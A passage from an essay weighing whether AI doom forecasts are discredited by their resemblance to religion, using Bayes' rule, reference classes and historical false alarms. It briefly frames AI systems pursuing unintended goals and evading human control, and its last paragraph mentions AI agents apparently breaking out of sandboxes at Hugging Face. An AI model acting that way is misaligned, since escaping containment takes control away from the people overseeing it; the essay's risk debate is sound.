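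Moynihan also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction, a difference that many critics of AI doom miss. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe and shows that history had a purpose. Extinction ends that order, because the only creatures who cared about right and wrong are gone while the physical world carries on. AI doom is a forecast of extinction in this sense. In Bostrom's paperclip story, people die because somebody gave a machine a badly chosen goal, not as a judgment on them or as part of a plan for history. A better engineer or a ban could have prevented their deaths.

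Some resemblances remain, and Moynihan describes one that fits the fear of AI much better than the Book of Revelation does. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who wanted to place no limits on God's freedom, imagined an agent with unlimited power over matter and minds, not bound by human ideas of goodness. They distinguished what God could do from what he had chosen to do, much as AI researchers distinguish an unaligned superintelligence from an aligned one. But this parallel hardly shows that the fear is irrational. Both groups noticed that great power does not guarantee benevolence, which is true whether or not God exists.

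Moynihan calls discrediting an idea by exposing its ancestry "genealogical undermining". In the dispute between Löwith and Blumenberg, he prefers Blumenberg's position. He was a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he had some interest in keeping the subject respectable, but his point also applies to people without that interest. He writes that those who scorn secular religions often assume their own viewpoint is free of theological residue. A French rationalist who traces the doomers' fear to Christianity would have to explain why the same argument doesn't discredit his own faith in progress, which Gray also traces to Christianity.

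### How earlier predictions turned out

According to algon33's *the doomers were right*, LeCun has compared fears of AI doom with old fears about coffee. The comparison is a version of the popular argument that people have always predicted disaster from new things and the disasters did not come.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes a historical version of this argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He excludes medieval millenarians, because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, and considers only fears that technology will destroy civilisation. He finds no popular fear of this kind before the end of the First World War. Politicians and writers across the West then began to expect that new weapons would end civilisation, and the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that air power would do so in the next war. Later generations feared nuclear fallout,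 overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and a planet too hot to live on. Landau-Taylor argues that intellectuals first show that a catastrophe is possible in principle, then claim without good reason that it will happen soon, and that the public loses interest after waiting twenty or thirty years.

This argument is better than Thelot's list because it compares AI doom with forecasts that also claimed support from science. It is also less dismissive. Landau-Taylor thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and wants the record of such forecasts to make them insist on a complete argument before they believe a new one.

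How much the record should count depends on which earlier predictions belong in it. Statisticians call this set the reference class. A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace shows how much the choice of class matters. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of a success next time at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). If AI doom is one more entry after the 200 on Thelot's list, its chance of being true is 1 in 202, or about 0.5 per cent. If it follows Landau-Taylor's seven technological alarms, counting the fear of new weapons between the wars as one, its chance is 1 in 9, or about 11 per cent. Neither figure is a serious estimate, since the rule treats all the forecasts as alike and leaves out anything else known about them. But the second figure is more than twenty times the first, and only the classification differs. Calling AI doom a religion puts it in the class with the worse record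 before anyone has looked at the argument.

Deciding which predictions failed is not simple either. Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failures, although he also reports that most wealthy countries made industry clean up during the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A warning that people heed looks like a false alarm afterwards, as Jonah found at Nineveh. The war Baldwin predicted did come, and Landau-Taylor estimates that it killed around 7 per cent of Europe's people. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation but had good reason to be alarmed. Global warming is still going on, so it seems too early to judge predictions about it.

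On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that people worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. He argues that a list of false alarms is no help until somebody shows that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he suspects that nobody could count them. He admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, for example, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard discovered how to produce one. This shows only that experts have sometimes been wrong about what is impossible. Alexander also mentions that coffee is a poor example for the sceptics, because rulers feared that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and people did so in France and elsewhere.

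Nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of human extinction. A list of past extinction forecasts would therefore contain only failures, even if one were about to come true, so those failures are weaker evidence against a new forecast than they seem.

It is not worthless, though. A man who has crossed a field seven times without stepping on a mine can reasonably conclude that it contains few mines, even though he could only draw a conclusion if he survived. If each crossing had carried an even chance of death, he would have had less than a one in a hundred chance of surviving all seven. Philosophers disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to the survival of humanity. Even if it does, past survival is only evidence about the kinds of danger we have already faced, and none of Landau-Taylor's earlier alarms was about a machine that could outthink the people trying to stop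 it.

### Whether the believers have evidence

For a secular rationalist, the most serious charge against doomers is that they have no evidence. In a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, made a similar charge against believers in the singularity. They called the belief fideistic. Fideism is the view that one ought to believe certain momentous things despite little or no evidence.

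Bringsjord and his co-authors compare the singularity with the miracles of the Christian creeds, not because it is supernatural but because it too is momentous, unseen and distant in time. They allow three ways of believing in such an event. A rationalist deduces it from premises that are at least probable, an empiricist relies on what people can perceive, and a fideist does neither. They then examine the main argument for the singularity, which has three premises:

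1. People will create AI of human ability.
2. That AI will create AI of more than human ability.
3. The improved AI will create a superintelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether the premises are probable. Bringsjord and his co-authors thought they were not. They wrote that in 2012 a sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any machine. They also wrote that no computer could program an arbitrary function from its mathematical description, even when the function was as simple as those in beginners' programming classes. They conceded that this "isn't much of an argument", but added that no advocate of the singularity had explained what a superhuman intelligence would have that people lack, apart from speed.

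Vernor Vinge replied in the same volume that the programming test sounded feasible with the computers of the day. He also thought that a mind equal to a human one but much faster would already be superhuman in a weak sense. Later developments support Vinge on the first point, since AI systems now routinely write far harder programs than a beginner's exercise and hold conversations too complex for a toddler to follow. The first premise, human-level AI, is therefore much better supported than it was, and a person who accepts it today is not relying on faith. Nobody has directly observed the step to a runaway superintelligence. But whether a belief is fideistic depends on the evidence available at the time, so critics have to reassess the charge as the evidence changes.

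The chapter is about the singularity, and the argument for AI doom requires further premises about goals and control. But a warning requires less support than a creed does. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 10 per cent thinks it will probably not happen, and is no more a fideist than a homeowner who insures against fire. The charge of fideism fits a doomer who is certain of extinction much better than it fits Coxon.

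Readers can fairly ask where the 10 per cent comes from. Landau-Taylor complains that forecasters feed guesses into elaborate models, so that a shared feeling looks like a calculation. He cites, for example, a long 2020 report on when transformative AI would arrive, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra admitted to modelling a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse. He is right that a graph cannot be more reliable than the assumptions behind it. That is a reason to distrust precise figures, including very low ones such as a sceptic's 0.1 per cent, which also rest on assumptions.

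Bringsjord and his co-authors wrote that their conclusion "in no way implies" that the singularity will not happen. De Ganay and Gillot also left the long term open.

Secular rationalism clearly supports only one of the three arguments, the demand for evidence. If science is the standard of public argument, a critic may reject a doomer's forecast because no evidence is offered when asked for, but not because it resembles the Book of Revelation. A French critic who rejects the forecast only because of the resemblance is therefore abandoning the rationalism that is supposed to explain his attitude.

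### How much a resemblance should count

A resemblance to religion could still be weak evidence against a forecast. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student's essay, takes this position. The student is 95 per cent sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious narratives and that this should lower their credibility to some degree, but does not know by how much. The student also admits to an extreme distrust of anything that looks like a religious narrative.

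Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what the amount depends on:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(resemblance if true) ÷ P(resemblance if false)

Resemblance to religion lowers the probability of a forecast only if false forecasts are more likely than true ones to resemble a religion. Suppose a reader who has not yet considered the resemblance gives AI doom a 5 per cent chance. Dividing that by the 95 per cent chance that it will not happen gives odds of about 0.053. If a false forecast of this kind has an 80 per cent chance of resembling a religion and a true one has a 60 per cent chance, the odds are multiplied by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They fall to about 0.039, which is a probability of about 3.8 per cent. If a true forecast has only a 10 per cent chance of resembling a religion, the multiplier is 0.125 and the probability falls to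 about 0.7 per cent.

These figures are only illustrations. Doomers and critics could probably agree on roughly 80 per cent for the first, because people who wrongly expect the end of the world often sound religious. They disagree about the other figure, which depends on how people would talk if AI really were about to kill everyone.

Doomers would say that if the danger were real, they would talk much as they do now. They would speak of the end of the world because it would be ending, they would be in a hurry, and few people would believe them at first. They would also borrow Christian imagery, since Western culture has little other language for the end of everything. A critic can answer that scientists who discovered real dangers, such as damage to the ozone layer, produced measurements and rather dull reports, with no talk of gods or immortality.

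They disagree partly because they have different features in mind. Urgency, talk of the end and demands that people change their behaviour follow from the content of the forecast, so these features are about as likely in a true forecast as in a false one and should hardly affect the odds. A promised paradise, a group of the saved or a leader whom nobody may contradict would not follow from the danger, so finding these among doomers would be a better reason for suspicion. But paradise and salvation belong mainly to the optimists' story. So for AI doom alone, the 60 per cent looks more reasonable than the 10 per cent.

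A reader may also count the resemblance twice. If they first put the probability of AI doom at 5 per cent rather than 10 because the idea sounded like a prophecy, it would be a mistake to lower the figure again on learning the word "millenarian".

A lower probability is not enough to support Thelot's conclusion about policy, because a government that would act on a 5 per cent chance of extinction would presumably also act on 3.8 per cent. Alexander warns that multiplying a small chance by an enormous disaster eventually leads to absurd demands, and that nobody has a good theory of where to stop. Still, 0.7 per cent is not a remote chance by the usual standards of safety, since homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in any one year.

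### Habits of a community and behaviour of machines

Scholars of religion make better use of the comparison when they use it to raise questions about how people behave. Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* describes communities that aim to perfect human rationality and deride religion, yet return to religious tropes and stories. An observer of such a community could ask whether members lose standing when they express doubt, whether failed predictions damage anyone's reputation, and whether newcomers ever hear the best objections. Bad answers would be a good reason to give less weight to the community's confidence, but not to reject an argument that outsiders had checked for themselves.

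The evidence about such habits is often ambiguous. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, added a note after readers took its title as a prediction for 2027. The note explained that 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year for AI of general human ability, and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor thinks caveats like these keep careful doomers from ever being proved wrong in public, but a careful scientist would have added the same note. If 2032 passes without such an AI, the forecasters' response will be clearer evidence.

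Comparing AI doom to religion can also improve people's thinking about what they hope for. Moynihan notices that some people expect an aligned superintelligence to supply a final answer to humanity's problems, and want to lock that answer in quickly and permanently. He connects this with the old religious promise of a perfect end to history, and thinks it encourages rashness. A doomer could agree, since doomers accuse AI companies of rashness. Moynihan considers the risks very real, and wants the theological echoes to make people more vigilant about how they frame them.

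The argument for AI doom depends on whether AI systems will keep getting more capable, whether they will pursue goals by means nobody intended, and whether people will be able to notice and stop them. The argument's resemblance to religion doesn't show what AI systems will do. Researchers can study all three questions in existing systems, though they have to extrapolate to more powerful ones.

Bayes' rule allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a test of AI agents gives an alarming result that is five times as likely if AI doom is true as if it is false. The same reader, who started at 5 per cent, would then move to about 21 per cent.

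| Chance that a true forecast would resemble a religion | Probability of AI doom after the comparison with religion | Probability after the comparison and the test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0% | 20.8% |
| 60% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| 30% | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 3.2% |

A reassuring result of the same strength would divide the odds by five instead. In the bottom row, the resemblance divides the odds by eight, which outweighs one alarming test but would not outweigh two independent ones. Researchers can keep running new tests, but the resemblance counts only once, no matter how many articles compare doomers with millenarians.

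People will disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is. LeCun, who blames the break-in at Hugging Face on bad sandboxes, would presumably say that it should hardly change the odds. Testing his view requires finding out what the agents did and whether better sandboxes would have contained them.
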